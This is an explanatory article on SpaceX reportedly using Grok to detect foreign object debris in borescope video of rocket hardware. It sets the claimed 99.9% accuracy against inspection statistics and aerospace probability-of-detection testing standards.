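# SpaceX's use of Grok to inspect aerospace parts and detect foreign objects

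## Foreign objects in rockets, and what Grok is

In November 2026, Kiko Dontchev, SpaceX's vice president of launch, said the company uses its AI model Grok to search aerospace hardware for foreign objects. He put Grok's accuracy at 99.9%, compared with about 94% for people, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *SpaceX уже доверила Grok контроль качества деталей* (Jin, 2026).

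A foreign object is anything in or on a part that does not belong there, such as a curl of metal from a drill, a dropped washer, a rag or a lost tool. The industry calls this foreign object debris, or FOD, though some documents use FOD to mean the damage the debris does. Outside the industry, the term comes up mostly in discussions of runways. In July 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed after running over a strip of metal from another aircraft during takeoff from Paris. Giannetti's *Beyond Concorde* traces some of today's work on automatic debris detection to that accident. Runway debris lies in the open on a flat surface, but the debris that worries rocket builders is in the dark inside pipes, tanks and engines, and they have to find it before the vehicle flies.

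### Foreign objects and defects

A defect is a fault in the part itself, such as a crack, a bad weld or a hole of the wrong diameter. Inspectors look for defects and foreign objects in different ways. A crack can run beneath the surface, so finding it often takes X-rays, ultrasound or a dye that seeps into openings too fine to see. NASA requires inspections of this kind on parts whose fracture could destroy a spacecraft. *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025) used SpaceX's inspection records to study whether NASA could drop some of these inspections.

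A foreign object usually lies on a surface, where an ordinary camera can see it if the camera can reach that far. But it has no standard shape or location, and it moves. A pipe that was clean on Monday can have a chip in it on Tuesday because someone drilled a bracket next to the open end. A defective part has to be repaired or scrapped, while a foreign object found in time can be removed with tweezers and some paperwork.

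Both searches belong to quality control, which means checking made parts against their requirements before anyone accepts them.

Most foreign objects come from the work itself. Drilling and milling throw off chips and leave burrs on edges that can break away weeks later. Bolts shave a little metal off the thread as they go in, and welding leaves spatter. Even the tape and plastic caps that technicians put over openings to keep dirt out become foreign objects if nobody removes them. Workers who crawl into a rocket also bring in tools, gloves and whatever is in their pockets. In *Starship Engineer, FOD Control* (2026), a job advert for its Texas rocket factory, SpaceX warns applicants that they will build flight hardware "in tight quarters" and work in cramped openings. It also asks the new engineer to get machined areas sealed and to press designers to eliminate hidden cavities where debris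 can lodge.

When propellant flows out of a rocket's tank, it carries loose objects, such as a stray washer, down the feed line toward the engine. Screens stop the larger objects, but a screen with enough debris on it starves the engine of propellant. Valves are more delicate because they seal by pressing two smooth surfaces together, and a single grain between those surfaces causes a leak. A bigger piece can jam the valve half open.

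Foreign objects are most dangerous in turbopumps. A turbopump is a pump, driven by a gas turbine, that forces propellant into the combustion chamber at high pressure. Its rotor turns thousands or tens of thousands of times a minute, with very narrow gaps between the moving and fixed parts. A chip caught in one of these gaps scrapes against the parts and heats them. This may cause only wear in a pump carrying kerosene or methane, but in one carrying liquid oxygen the hot spot can start a fire, since many metals that are harmless in air burn in high-pressure oxygen. The pump's own metal then feeds the fire, which can destroy the engine before the flight computer can shut it down.

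### Two engine failures

On 28 October 2014 an Antares rocket took off from Wallops Island, Virginia, on a flight called Orb-3, with a Cygnus cargo ship bound for the International Space Station. Just over 15 seconds later one of its two main engines exploded. The rocket fell back next to the pad and burned, along with about 2,300 kilograms of cargo. Nobody was hurt. The rocket's AJ26 engines were modified NK-33s, which Soviet engineers had designed and built in the early 1970s for their moon rocket.

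NASA set up a review team independent of Orbital ATK, the rocket's maker. NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015) states firmly that the rotor in an engine's liquid-oxygen turbopump shifted out of position, moving parts then rubbed against stationary ones inside a seal, and the friction started a fire in the oxygen.

The team could not settle why the rotor had shifted. It listed three credible root causes and concluded that any one of them, or a combination, could have destroyed the engine:

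- The pump's design made the loads on its bearings hard to control, and nobody had tested the old engine thoroughly enough for its new job.
- A machining error had left a defect in the housing around a bearing.
- Debris had got into the pump.

The team's forensic work identified debris, titanium and silica, that had been in the engine before the wreckage hit the beach, but the team could not determine how much had been there. The recovered impeller, the wheel that drives the liquid, had no significant damage from particles, which ruled out large amounts. The team found "no clear forensic evidence" that debris had led to the failure, directly or indirectly. But it thought the debris and the machining defect could have made failure more likely in a pump that was already sensitive.

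The case for the machining defect also had gaps. Another AJ26, which failed on a test stand in May 2014, had a similar flaw in the same place, but so did a test engine from 1998 that had come through extensive ground testing. The team could not tell whether the flaw in the 1998 engine came from a manufacturing error or wear. Orb-3 is therefore a better example of how hard it is to rule out debris after a failure than of debris destroying a rocket. A good record of the inside of the pump and its feed lines, made before they were closed up, would at least have narrowed down how much debris was there at the start. Among other things, the team recommended closer verification that engines meet their cleanliness requirements.

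The other case is older, and the official verdict was much firmer. On 30 January 2007, a Zenit-3SL rocket stood on Odyssey, Sea Launch's floating launch platform in the Pacific. According to witnesses cited by RussianSpaceWeb, its RD-171M engine ignited, the rocket tilted, and a fireball hid everything. The explosion destroyed the NSS-8 communications satellite. Spaceflight Now reported that no one was injured because the crew were on a command ship four miles away. The platform lost a 250-tonne steel flame deflector but had little other major damage, according to The Space Review.

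The first public explanation came from *Sea Launch Commander home* (Bergin, 2007), which cited unnamed sources as saying that investigators had cleared the engine and now suspected a burst oxygen feed line or a failed valve. Weeks later, a Russian-Ukrainian government commission blamed the engine. Satellite Today's *Sea Launch Explosion Deemed An Engine Failure* (2007) reported that on 13 March Igor Panarin, press secretary of Russia's space agency, said the commission had "established" that the engine failed after a metal particle accidentally entered its pump. The Ukrainian design bureau Yuzhnoye announced the same finding that day and called the particle a foreign metal object, according to Interfax's *Failure of first stage engine responsible for Zenit-3SL crash*.

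The launch company, Sea Launch (2007), was more careful. In a statement of 3 April, it said only that an anomaly in the first-stage engine had ended thrust early and that its own oversight board was meeting the commission's representatives that week. According to a later summary of the review board's finding in Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), a metallic object lodged between the moving and stationary parts of the liquid-oxygen pump, and the heat of friction ignited it.

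The two inquiries describe nearly identical fires. Investigators concluded that a metal object started the Zenit fire, but they could not connect the debris they found in the Orb-3 pump to that fire. Both engines drive the turbine with hot, oxygen-rich gas, which is efficient but leaves little margin for error. Raptor, the engine of SpaceX's large Starship rocket, drives its oxygen pump in the same way.

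### How people keep foreign objects out

Aerospace manufacturers run formal programmes against foreign objects. A standard, AS9146, covers these programmes, and SpaceX says in its advert that Starship production must follow it. *Foreign Object Elimination* (2024), a plan from a smaller firm, CFD Research, sets out, for example, how the company "prevents, detects, and removes" debris during manufacturing. One appendix covers the markings for prevention areas, and another sorts findings by category. Details vary between factories, but the usual sequence is as follows.

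First, managers mark off a zone around open hardware and set rules for entering it. The rules ban food, loose jewellery and pens in breast pockets, and sometimes require overalls and hairnets. They are stricter for zones closer to an open tank or engine.

Next, technicians count their parts and tools. Parts come in kits that hold exactly what the job needs. If a job takes twelve bolts, a bolt left in the tray means one wasn't installed, and an empty tray with only eleven bolts in place means one is loose in the hardware. Each tool has its own cut-out in a foam drawer, which the technician checks before and after the shift. If a socket is missing, work stops until someone finds it.

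During the job, technicians vacuum up chips after drilling each hole instead of at the end of the day, and they cap every opening they are not using.

An inspector then looks for debris, using a torch and a mirror where the eye can reach and a borescope elsewhere. A borescope is a small camera and lamp on the end of a long thin tube, which the inspector feeds down the pipe while watching a screen. Each glint could be a chip, a weld bead, a drop of cleaning fluid or the reflection of the lamp, and the inspector has to judge which. A long pipe yields many minutes of video, nearly all of it showing clean metal.

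Before a technician bolts or welds the last cover on, someone photographs the inside. The team can consult these close-out photographs if a question comes up later about the closed volume. Finally, the technician signs that the work is done and the volume is clean, and an inspector who did not do the work also signs. If somebody finds an object at any point, the team records it, sets the hardware aside until the issue is resolved, and tries to work out where the object came from. Auditors periodically check whether people follow these steps.

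The counting steps work well for tools and fasteners but are useless for chips, because nobody knows how many chips a drill has made. Protection against the small debris that a turbopump tolerates worst therefore depends entirely on cleaning and visual inspection. Researchers have long run experiments on how well people inspect. Jin reports that, until recently, specialists at SpaceX went through the borescope footage by hand.

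Grok takes over only one step in this sequence, judging the footage. In Dontchev's description, an inspector still runs the borescope along the tube, and Grok then analyses the video. Like a person watching the same video, Grok can't see a chip behind a bend that the camera never reached. SpaceX also does not rely on video alone. In its August 2026 advert, it asks for someone to evaluate and introduce automated detection systems, millimetre-wave radar and mechanical sweeping equipment, alongside the older work of tool tracking and kits.

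### Grok

xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023, built Grok as a chatbot for the general public. Grok is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Engineers train most inspection software for one kind of part and one kind of fault, whereas a user can show a vision-language model a picture of a pipe and ask in plain English whether anything in it looks out of place.

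SpaceX and xAI were separate companies until early 2026. On 2 February, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, ahead of a planned stock-market listing (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press). The AI unit is now called SpaceXAI. The purchase probably also helped with inspection, because American export law restricts who may see technical data on rockets, and a company that owns the model does not have to send footage of its engines to an outside supplier.

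New versions of Grok have come quickly. In July 2026, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor introduced Grok 4.5, which they aimed at programming and other computer work (Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*). Musk attributed the faster pace to dozens of leading engineers from Starship and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, who had given much of their time to AI, according to *太空人做“硅基人”* (东方财富网, 2026), an article on a Chinese finance site. Grok 4.7 followed in September, and one of its selling points was the ability to work on longer tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

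Grok 4.7 was about six weeks old when Dontchev spoke, so it is the natural candidate for the model behind the 99.9% figure. But in the remarks Jin quotes, Dontchev said only "Grok". The trials may have used an earlier version, or one that SpaceX had adapted to its own hardware. Hong (2026) reports in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk told SpaceX staff in August that Grok was training on company data, which makes the second possibility plausible. If that data includes old inspection footage labeled with the inspectors' verdicts, the model in the factory could be much better at this task than the public one.

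### How much SpaceX builds

The motive for automating inspection is the volume of hardware SpaceX has to inspect. Its Falcon rockets flew more than 130 times in 2024. SpaceX inspects and reuses the boosters, but every flight uses up a new second stage, so the factory has to build one roughly every three days.

Starship flies far less often. It launched five times in 2025, and three of those flights ended in explosions, according to a ProPublica investigation of the danger to airliners. It first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, despite a Raptor engine shutting down during the climb (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship Has Finally Gone Orbital. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Each complete vehicle has 39 Raptors with two turbopumps each, or 78 turbopumps to keep clean. A few launches a year would not by themselves overwhelm a team of inspectors, but SpaceX designs the whole production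 line for a much higher rate.

The largest numbers are in satellites. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres in orbit. That is 100 times as many as Starlink has, which is about 10,000, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026). To launch the full number by the authorisation's 2040 deadline, SpaceX would have to build some 70,000 satellites a year, or close to 200 a day, starting now. The company may well build far fewer, since the million is a maximum. Even a tenth of that would mean building about 20 satellites a day, as well as the rockets to carry them.

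## What SpaceX's vice president of launch said

Dontchev made his remarks in early November 2026, apparently at the UP.Summit, a conference in Florida. Mansour (2026), who covered his appearance there for the Arabic-language news site El Badil, describes a talk mostly about other subjects. Dontchev, who has spent 16 years at SpaceX, said it had become an infrastructure company that was building on the ground and in low Earth orbit, and that it planned to build on the Moon soon and then on Mars.

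Dontchev cited AI as a reason the work was going faster. He said progress with it had been slow a year earlier but had sped up enormously in 2026, and that engineering tasks that once took hours or days now took seconds or minutes. Mansour adds that SpaceX uses Grok to automate the detection of debris and foreign objects, but gives no accuracy figure. The time savings Dontchev described are for engineering work in general and may not carry over to inspection, where someone still has to push a borescope down the pipe.

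### The quotation

The accuracy figure comes from the article Jin published on 10 November, which quotes Dontchev in Russian and credits the American technology site Ars Technica. Dontchev presumably spoke English, so an English version of the quotation is a translation of a translation, and its exact wording isn't very reliable.

In the quotation, Dontchev says SpaceX has automated the detection of foreign objects. He says human inspectors examine a tube with a borescope "about 94% perfectly", while Grok, analysing the same video, does it "99.9% perfectly". Both figures come from SpaceX. Jin calls them "accuracy", but "perfectly" could refer to any of several measures.

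The quotation is about foreign objects, but Jin writes in the headline that Grok finds defects with 99.9% accuracy. The confusion may come from a second use of AI that the article describes. Jin writes that "similar algorithms" check Starlink equipment, including customers' home terminals, and make it less likely that a manufacturing defect goes unnoticed. Jin gives no figure for these checks and doesn't say whether the algorithms are Grok.

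The 99.9% figure would not apply to the terminals. A factory makes many identical terminals and can photograph each one from the same angle under the same light. Borescope video changes whenever the probe turns, so the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

### How SpaceX compared Grok with people

Grok analysed the same video as the inspectors, so the gap between 94% and 99.9% should come from how well each interpreted it.

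It is less clear whether the people and Grok worked under the same conditions. An inspector at the tube has to steer the probe and keep track of where it has been while watching the screen. Grok gets a finished recording. If the 94% comes from inspectors working live, some of the gap is due to the steering, and the same people might do better reviewing a recording they could pause. The quotation reads as if the inspectors worked live, but the manual analysis Jin mentions sounds more like people reviewing recordings.

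SpaceX also needed an answer key. To know that people are right 94% of the time, it has to know what was really in each tube, and it can't get that from a single inspector's verdict. There are a few ways to do it:

- Staff can plant known objects in clean tubes and film them. The key is then almost certain to be right, but the staff choose the objects, and a washer is much easier to plant (and to spot) than a sliver of metal from a drill.
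- Several inspectors can go through each video slowly and agree on a verdict. The objects are then real, but the key leaves out anything that the whole group overlooks.
- Experts can recheck only the videos on which Grok and the first inspector disagree. This is the cheapest way, but an object that both of them missed never gets a second look, so it counts as a correct "clean" verdict for both. The scores of both come out too high.

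Dontchev did not say which of these SpaceX used, if any.

### Training on company data

In August 2026, SpaceX released a video of a half-hour speech by Musk to its staff. *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文*, a Chinese translation by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), has Musk saying that he now tries to hold such a meeting after each quarterly earnings call, because that is more or less the only time he is allowed to talk about these matters. This was probably the meeting where he announced the plan to train Grok on company data and, as Hong reports, told employees that they would be Grok's "parents".

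According to Tech Brew, Musk did not explain how SpaceX would collect or use the data, and it was unclear whether employees could opt out. He encouraged them to use the company's AI to help "make it better". Meta had tried something similar in April, when it told workers it would record their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. Many of them objected, and Meta paused the effort after the tracking data leaked inside the company.

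A model can learn to operate a computer from keystrokes and clicks, but not to tell a metal chip from a weld bead. If SpaceX also trains Grok on old inspection footage and the inspectors' verdicts, the training data will include the inspectors' mistakes. Scattered mistakes do limited harm because correct verdicts on similar pictures outnumber them, and a model trained this way can become more accurate than the people who labelled its examples. Shared mistakes are worse because the model learns to repeat them. If most inspectors take a certain kind of chip for a harmless reflection, Grok will do the same, and a test that uses their verdicts as its answer key will count the error as correct.

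It is unknown whether any of this training contributed to the 99.9% figure. Dontchev spoke less than three months after Musk's speech, which is enough time to adapt an existing model to a narrow task, but SpaceX may also have started earlier.

SpaceX employees already seem to use Grok widely. Jin quotes a company representative, presumably Dontchev, as saying that every employee, including technicians and technical managers, had begun using "this system" in daily work, and that it had levelled the playing field and helped people develop faster in their jobs. The remark makes more sense if it is about Grok in general, because most employees don't inspect tubes, although its position after the article's paragraph on Starlink terminals suggests that it is about inspection software.

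SpaceX also sells Grok, so a good result in its own factory is useful advertising. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 117 million people used Grok but only 1.9 million paid for it. According to Ramp, which tracks AI adoption, 3% of businesses had adopted xAI, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Kyle Poyar, a former operating partner at a venture capital firm, told Fortune that people who don't use Grok regularly for "sticky high-value use cases" would probably never pay for it. Such uses would certainly include checking rocket engines for debris. *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the team announced a three-day livestream in September about its own use of Grok, but the topics were product development, marketing and customer support rather than parts inspection.

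### What SpaceX has left open

Neither Jin nor Mansour gives the details that an engineer would need to judge the system or copy it:

- Which hardware Grok checks. Dontchev mentions only a tube, which could be a propellant line on a Falcon or a passage in a Raptor engine. Given the August job advert for Starship, Grok may not have been in use there yet, or SpaceX may have wanted other methods alongside it.
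- What camera and lighting the inspectors use, and the smallest object that shows up in the video.
- Which version of Grok does the work, and whether SpaceX adapted it.
- How large the test was. Dontchev does not say how many videos and inspectors it involved, how many of the videos contained an object, or what the objects were.
- How often Grok flags a clean tube. Every false alarm costs an inspector's time, and if there are too many, people start to dismiss them.
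- Whether a person confirms each verdict. If inspectors still watch every video, Grok is a second pair of eyes and saves little labour. If they look only at the footage Grok flags, SpaceX saves most of the viewing time, but an object that Grok misses stays in the tube unless a later check finds it. Dontchev's statement that SpaceX has "automated" detection fits the second arrangement better, though people also use the word for software that only assists an inspector.

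## What 99.9% accuracy can mean

An inspector can be right in two ways, by flagging an object that is there or by passing something clean, and there are two matching ways to be wrong. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA manual for testing inspection methods, lay out the four outcomes in a table. They have defects in mind, but the table works equally well for foreign objects:

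| Verdict | Object present | No object present |
|---|---|---|
| "Not clean" | Find | False alarm |
| "Clean" | Miss | Correct pass |

Counting the items in each box gives four measures:

- Accuracy = (finds + correct passes) ÷ all items
- Detection rate = finds ÷ (finds + misses)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)
- Base rate = (finds + misses) ÷ all items

The detection rate depends only on the items that contain an object, and the false-alarm rate only on the clean ones. Accuracy blends the two, in proportions that depend on the base rate:

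accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

If objects are rare, the first product is tiny, and accuracy comes down almost entirely to how often the inspector passes clean items.

### A million images

Take an invented example. A factory has 1,000,000 images of the insides of tubes, and 1,000 of them show a foreign object, so the base rate is 0.1%. Here is how three systems would score on them:

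| System | Finds | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "clean" | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Finds half the objects and raises no false alarms | 500 | 500 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Has a 99.9% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 999 | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |

The system that always answers "clean" finds none of the 1,000 objects, yet it is exactly as accurate as the one that finds 999. The most accurate system leaves 500 objects in the tubes. Switching from it to the system with the 99.9% detection rate would catch 499 more objects but add 999 false alarms, which is a good trade if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. A miss can destroy an engine, while a false alarm usually means that someone has to look at the video again.

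For safety, the miss rate matters most. NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE* calculates the risk from a flaw by multiplying three probabilities: that the flaw exists, that inspection misses it, and that it then causes a failure. Better inspection lowers only the probability of a miss.

For the inspectors' workload, what matters is how many alarms are real:

share of alarms that are real = finds ÷ (finds + false alarms)

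The system with the 99.9% detection rate raises 1,998 alarms, and half of them are real. That share depends heavily on how many images show an object. About 91% of the alarms would be real if 10,000 of the million images showed one, and about 9% if only 100 did.

Real base rates can be even lower than the 0.1% in the example. Leser and colleagues studied three years of inspection records covering 33,630 bolt holes, in which inspectors found six crack-like features, or about one in 5,600 holes. NASA puts the rate at no more than 0.04% with 95% confidence. Someone who called every hole clean without looking would have agreed with the records 99.98% of the time. A system with a 99.9% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 34 false alarms alongside the six real ones. Loose chips may well be more common than cracks, since every drilled hole produces some.

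A detector can also be poor despite high accuracy when the base rate is less extreme. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study of an algorithm that looked for cracks in concrete bridges. It was about 90% accurate, but it mistook most surface irregularities for cracks.

The formula for accuracy also limits what SpaceX's two figures can mean. Suppose people judge 94% of images correctly, and one image in 1,000 shows an object. Missed objects can then account for at most 0.1 percentage points of the 6% they get wrong, and the rest must be false alarms. Inspectors would be wrongly flagging about one clean image in 17, which seems far too many for professionals. More likely, the 94% and the 99.9% are detection rates, or SpaceX ran its test on footage with many more objects than usual. The figures could also be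 for whole tubes rather than images.

### Images or parts

Suppose it takes 200 images to cover a part, and the system has a 0.1% false-alarm rate per image. If the errors are independent, the chance that a clean part gets through all 200 images without a false alarm is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the system flags about 18% of clean parts. To flag only 0.1% of clean parts, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000 clean images.

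The base rate also depends on whether the unit is an image or a part. At 200 images per part, the million images cover 5,000 parts. If each of the 1,000 objects appears in one image and no part has more than one object, then 20% of the parts contain an object. Always answering "clean" would then be right for only 80% of parts. The system with the 99.9% detection rate wrongly flags about 725 of the 4,000 clean parts, so its accuracy is about 85% by part, though still 99.9% by image.

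Errors in a video are correlated from frame to frame. A weld bead that looks like a chip in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so false alarms are concentrated on a few parts, and the system flags fewer than 18% of the clean ones. The correlation also makes real objects harder to find. If a model has a 50% chance of spotting a chip in any one frame, ten independent frames would give it a 99.9% chance of spotting the chip at least once. But ten frames from almost the same angle may give it little more chance than a single frame.

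### Detection and size

A detection rate is an average over the objects in the test, and large objects are easier to find than small ones. Engineers therefore prefer a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw or object of a given size.

To make one, they collect test pieces with flaws of known size, have someone inspect them, and record each flaw as a hit or a miss. They then fit an S-shaped curve through the results. A common choice is

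ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(a)

where *p* is the probability of detection and *a* is the size of the flaw. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of finding it. The number β₁ sets how steeply those odds rise with size, and β₀ shifts the whole curve towards smaller or larger flaws. The engineers choose the two numbers that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

Kompanets and colleagues did this for a neural network that detects cracks in photographs of steel bridges. They used 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the crack's length. With *a* in millimetres, they got β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858. The formula then gives a detection rate of about 52% for a 10-millimetre crack and 89% for a 100-millimetre one. The same network could therefore get either score, depending on which cracks the testers chose.

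Engineers often summarise the curve by a₉₀, the size at which detection reaches 90%. A smaller a₉₀ usually means a better inspection. For the bridge network, a₉₀ is about 117 millimetres. If the curve kept its shape, detection would reach 99.9% only for a crack 28 metres long. Nobody should extend the curve that far, but the result shows how much harder 99.9% is to reach than 90% when a curve flattens out near the top.

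Some flaws are also harder to see than others of the same size. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) generated X-ray images of a weld with 105 simulated cracks. Five people inspected the full set twice, about a week apart. The researchers estimated that a crack became just noticeable at an average depth of 33 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). This threshold varied much more between cracks (a standard deviation of about 15 microns) than between people (about 4 microns). Some cracks were narrower than others, some lay under thicker metal, and the uneven surface of the weld bead camouflaged some.

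Foreign objects probably vary at least as much. A washer lying flat in a tube looks different from the same washer on its edge, and a chip may or may not catch the light. Distance also matters, because doubling the camera's distance from an object halves the number of pixels per millimetre. Kompanets and colleagues added this resolution to their formula as a second variable alongside crack length, and found that detection improved as resolution increased. A similar test of borescope video would have to record each object's size and its distance from the probe.

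### 90% detection with 95% confidence

A test uses a limited number of flaws, so an inspector can do well by luck. Aerospace engineers allow for this by asking for 90% detection with 95% confidence, or 90/95 for short. If the true detection rate were below 90%, the inspector would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. According to Koshti and colleagues, NASA requires 90/95 for inspecting metal parts of crewed spacecraft when a fracture in the part could be catastrophic.

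The simplest way to meet it is to inspect 29 flaws of the same size and find every one. An inspector with a detection rate of exactly 90% would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, which is 4.7%. With 28 flaws the probability is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of an online handbook on aircraft design, reports that finding 28 out of 28 shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 89.9%.

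An inspector who misses one of the 29 flaws must find at least 17 more without another miss, for a total of 45 out of 46. With two misses, the minimum is 59 out of 61.

The method is crude. Someone with a true detection rate of 97.6% has about an even chance of missing at least one of the 29 flaws and failing, and even at 99.5% the chance of failing is about one in seven. A perfect score supports a claim of no more than 90% detection, and the test covers only one size of flaw. For these reasons, AFGROW describes fitting the whole curve as the preferred approach. According to Koshti and colleagues, this takes at least 40 to 60 flaws of various sizes. Engineers can then draw a 95% confidence limit around the curve and read off a₉₀/₉₅, a cautious estimate of the flaw size at which detection reaches 90%. The standard reference for such studies is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive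 Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which is guidance and not a requirement.

A claim of 99.9% detection needs far more evidence. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give a formula for detectors of contraband that applies to any test with independent yes-or-no results:

number of objects = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(detection rate), rounded up

At 95% confidence, this gives:

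| Detection rate to prove | Objects needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

To show that a system misses fewer than one object in 1,000, testers therefore need 2,995 test objects, and the system has to find them all. If they allow one miss, they need about 4,740. A system that misses only one object in 2,000 would still have a 22% chance of finding all 2,995. A smaller test in which the system finds 999 of 1,000 objects also gives a detection rate of 99.9%, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 99.5%.

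The test objects also have to be different from one another. Koshti and colleagues do not let testers make up for a shortage of flawed specimens by measuring the same ones again. Xia and colleagues explain that four inspectors each looking at the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector looking at 400 different flaws. Counting the repeats as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. By the same reasoning, a test that uses 2,995 frames of one washer has tested only one washer.

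Gilliam and colleagues warn that demands close to 100% can lead to "impossibly large numbers" of tests. This is a serious problem for cracks because realistic ones are expensive to make. Xia and colleagues used simulation partly because putting more than 100 physical flaws into a weld would have cost too much. Foreign objects are much cheaper because workers at a rocket factory can sweep up thousands of real chips from around the machines and drop them into tubes, although someone still has to film and remove each one. SpaceX could therefore run a test with 2,995 objects. Waiting for that many to turn up by themselves would take much longer, because at one object per 1,000 images, SpaceX would need about three million images.

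The same formula applies to false alarms. If a system raises none on 2,995 independent clean images, we can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This part of the test should be easier because a well-run factory has plenty of clean footage.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Many detection systems give each image a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Bismut and Straub (2021) point out in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* that moving the threshold changes the entire probability-of-detection curve. At one extreme the system flags every image, which gives a detection rate of 100% for flaws of every size, and at the other it flags none.

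The bridge network scores its findings from 0 to 1, and Kompanets and colleagues set the threshold for reporting a crack at just 0.01. At that setting, the network raised false alarms in 20% of images and missed 10% of the cracks. They preferred this to a higher threshold because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a missed crack may make the bridge unsafe.

Koshti and colleagues describe a more formal way to choose the threshold for instruments whose signal, such as a voltage, grows with the size of the flaw. Testers measure at least ten flawed specimens and take at least 40 readings where there is no flaw. From the flawed specimens, they calculate the highest threshold that still gives 90% detection with 95% confidence. In one worked example, 11 signals average 535 with a standard deviation of 119, and the highest threshold is 265 after an allowance for the small sample. From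 the flaw-free readings, they calculate the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms to 1%, also with 95% confidence.

If the limit for false alarms is below the limit for detection, any threshold between them meets both conditions, and one in the middle leaves some margin on both sides. If the limit for false alarms is above the limit for detection, no threshold meets both conditions and the method fails the test. The testers can then settle for finding only larger flaws, accept more false alarms, or try to make the signal less noisy.

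This method needs so few specimens because it uses the strength of each signal and assumes that the signals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, so if Grok answers only "clean" or "not clean", SpaceX needs the larger specimen numbers from Gilliam and colleagues' formula.

The wording of a prompt can also act as a vision-language model's threshold, even if nobody sets a number. Instructing the model to report anything that might be out of place will probably produce more finds and more false alarms than instructing it to report only definite foreign objects. A high detection rate is therefore easy to get if nobody counts the false alarms.

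### A fair comparison with specialists

People and software should inspect the same items. Cracks differed greatly in Xia and colleagues' experiment, so if they inspect different sets, whichever gets the easier one could score higher without being better. In the bridge study, Kompanets and colleagues found that their network did better than human inspectors on cracks up to about 150 millimetres long, but the human results came from earlier work on other cracks. One of the two human curves came from an experiment in which no crack was longer than about 137 millimetres, so its values for longer cracks are extrapolations.

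Viewing conditions also affect accuracy. Xia and colleagues at first let each inspector adjust how the X-ray images appeared on the screen. The inspectors missed far more flaws that way, so the researchers had to fix the display settings and repeat the test. If they had compared the first results with a computer's, they would have blamed the inspectors for misses caused by the display settings.

The answer key has to come from a source other than the inspectors in the test. The inspectors should not know which items contain an object, and they should receive the items in random order. For software, the equivalent is to keep the test images out of the training data, as Kompanets and colleagues did with the 239 photographs they used for their curve.

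A realistic base rate is harder to arrange, because a test with one object per 1,000 images needs an enormous number of images. For software that judges each image separately, testers can include extra objects, measure the detection and false-alarm rates, and use the formulas above to calculate how the system would perform at the factory's base rate. This method is riskier with people, who may search differently when they rarely find anything. To measure their performance fairly, testers may have to plant a few objects in their ordinary work over many weeks.

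Finally, the comparison needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for both people and software. Suppose people find 94% of objects and wrongly flag 1% of clean tubes, while software finds 99.9% and wrongly flags 10%. The software may be better at telling chips from reflections, or it may just have a lower threshold for flagging. Testers can find out by raising the software's threshold until it also flags 1% of clean tubes, then comparing detection rates. Koshti and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can cast doubt on the detection rate, and they want every test to include enough places known to be free of flaws.

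Even a good test measures performance only under its own conditions. Koshti and colleagues report that inspectors have done worse on real hardware than in their demonstrations, and recommend checking regularly whether readings from clean areas have changed. A new borescope, lamp or model version can change software's results, even though software does not get tired. SpaceX would have to repeat the test for each version of Grok it uses in the factory.

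## How well people find defects, alone and with machine help

If the 94% that SpaceX gives for its own specialists is a detection rate, they are much better than most inspectors. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual error rate in visual inspection at 20% to 30%, with most errors being misses. The lowest rate it cites, one error in 1,000, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Grok's 99.9% would match that rate on a more complex task.

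The main experiments on inspectors used weapon parts, a cracked aircraft and pictures of luggage. Chips in a tube look different, but inspectors search for them in a similar way. They scan a large area that is nearly always clean, then judge whatever stands out.

### Experienced inspectors

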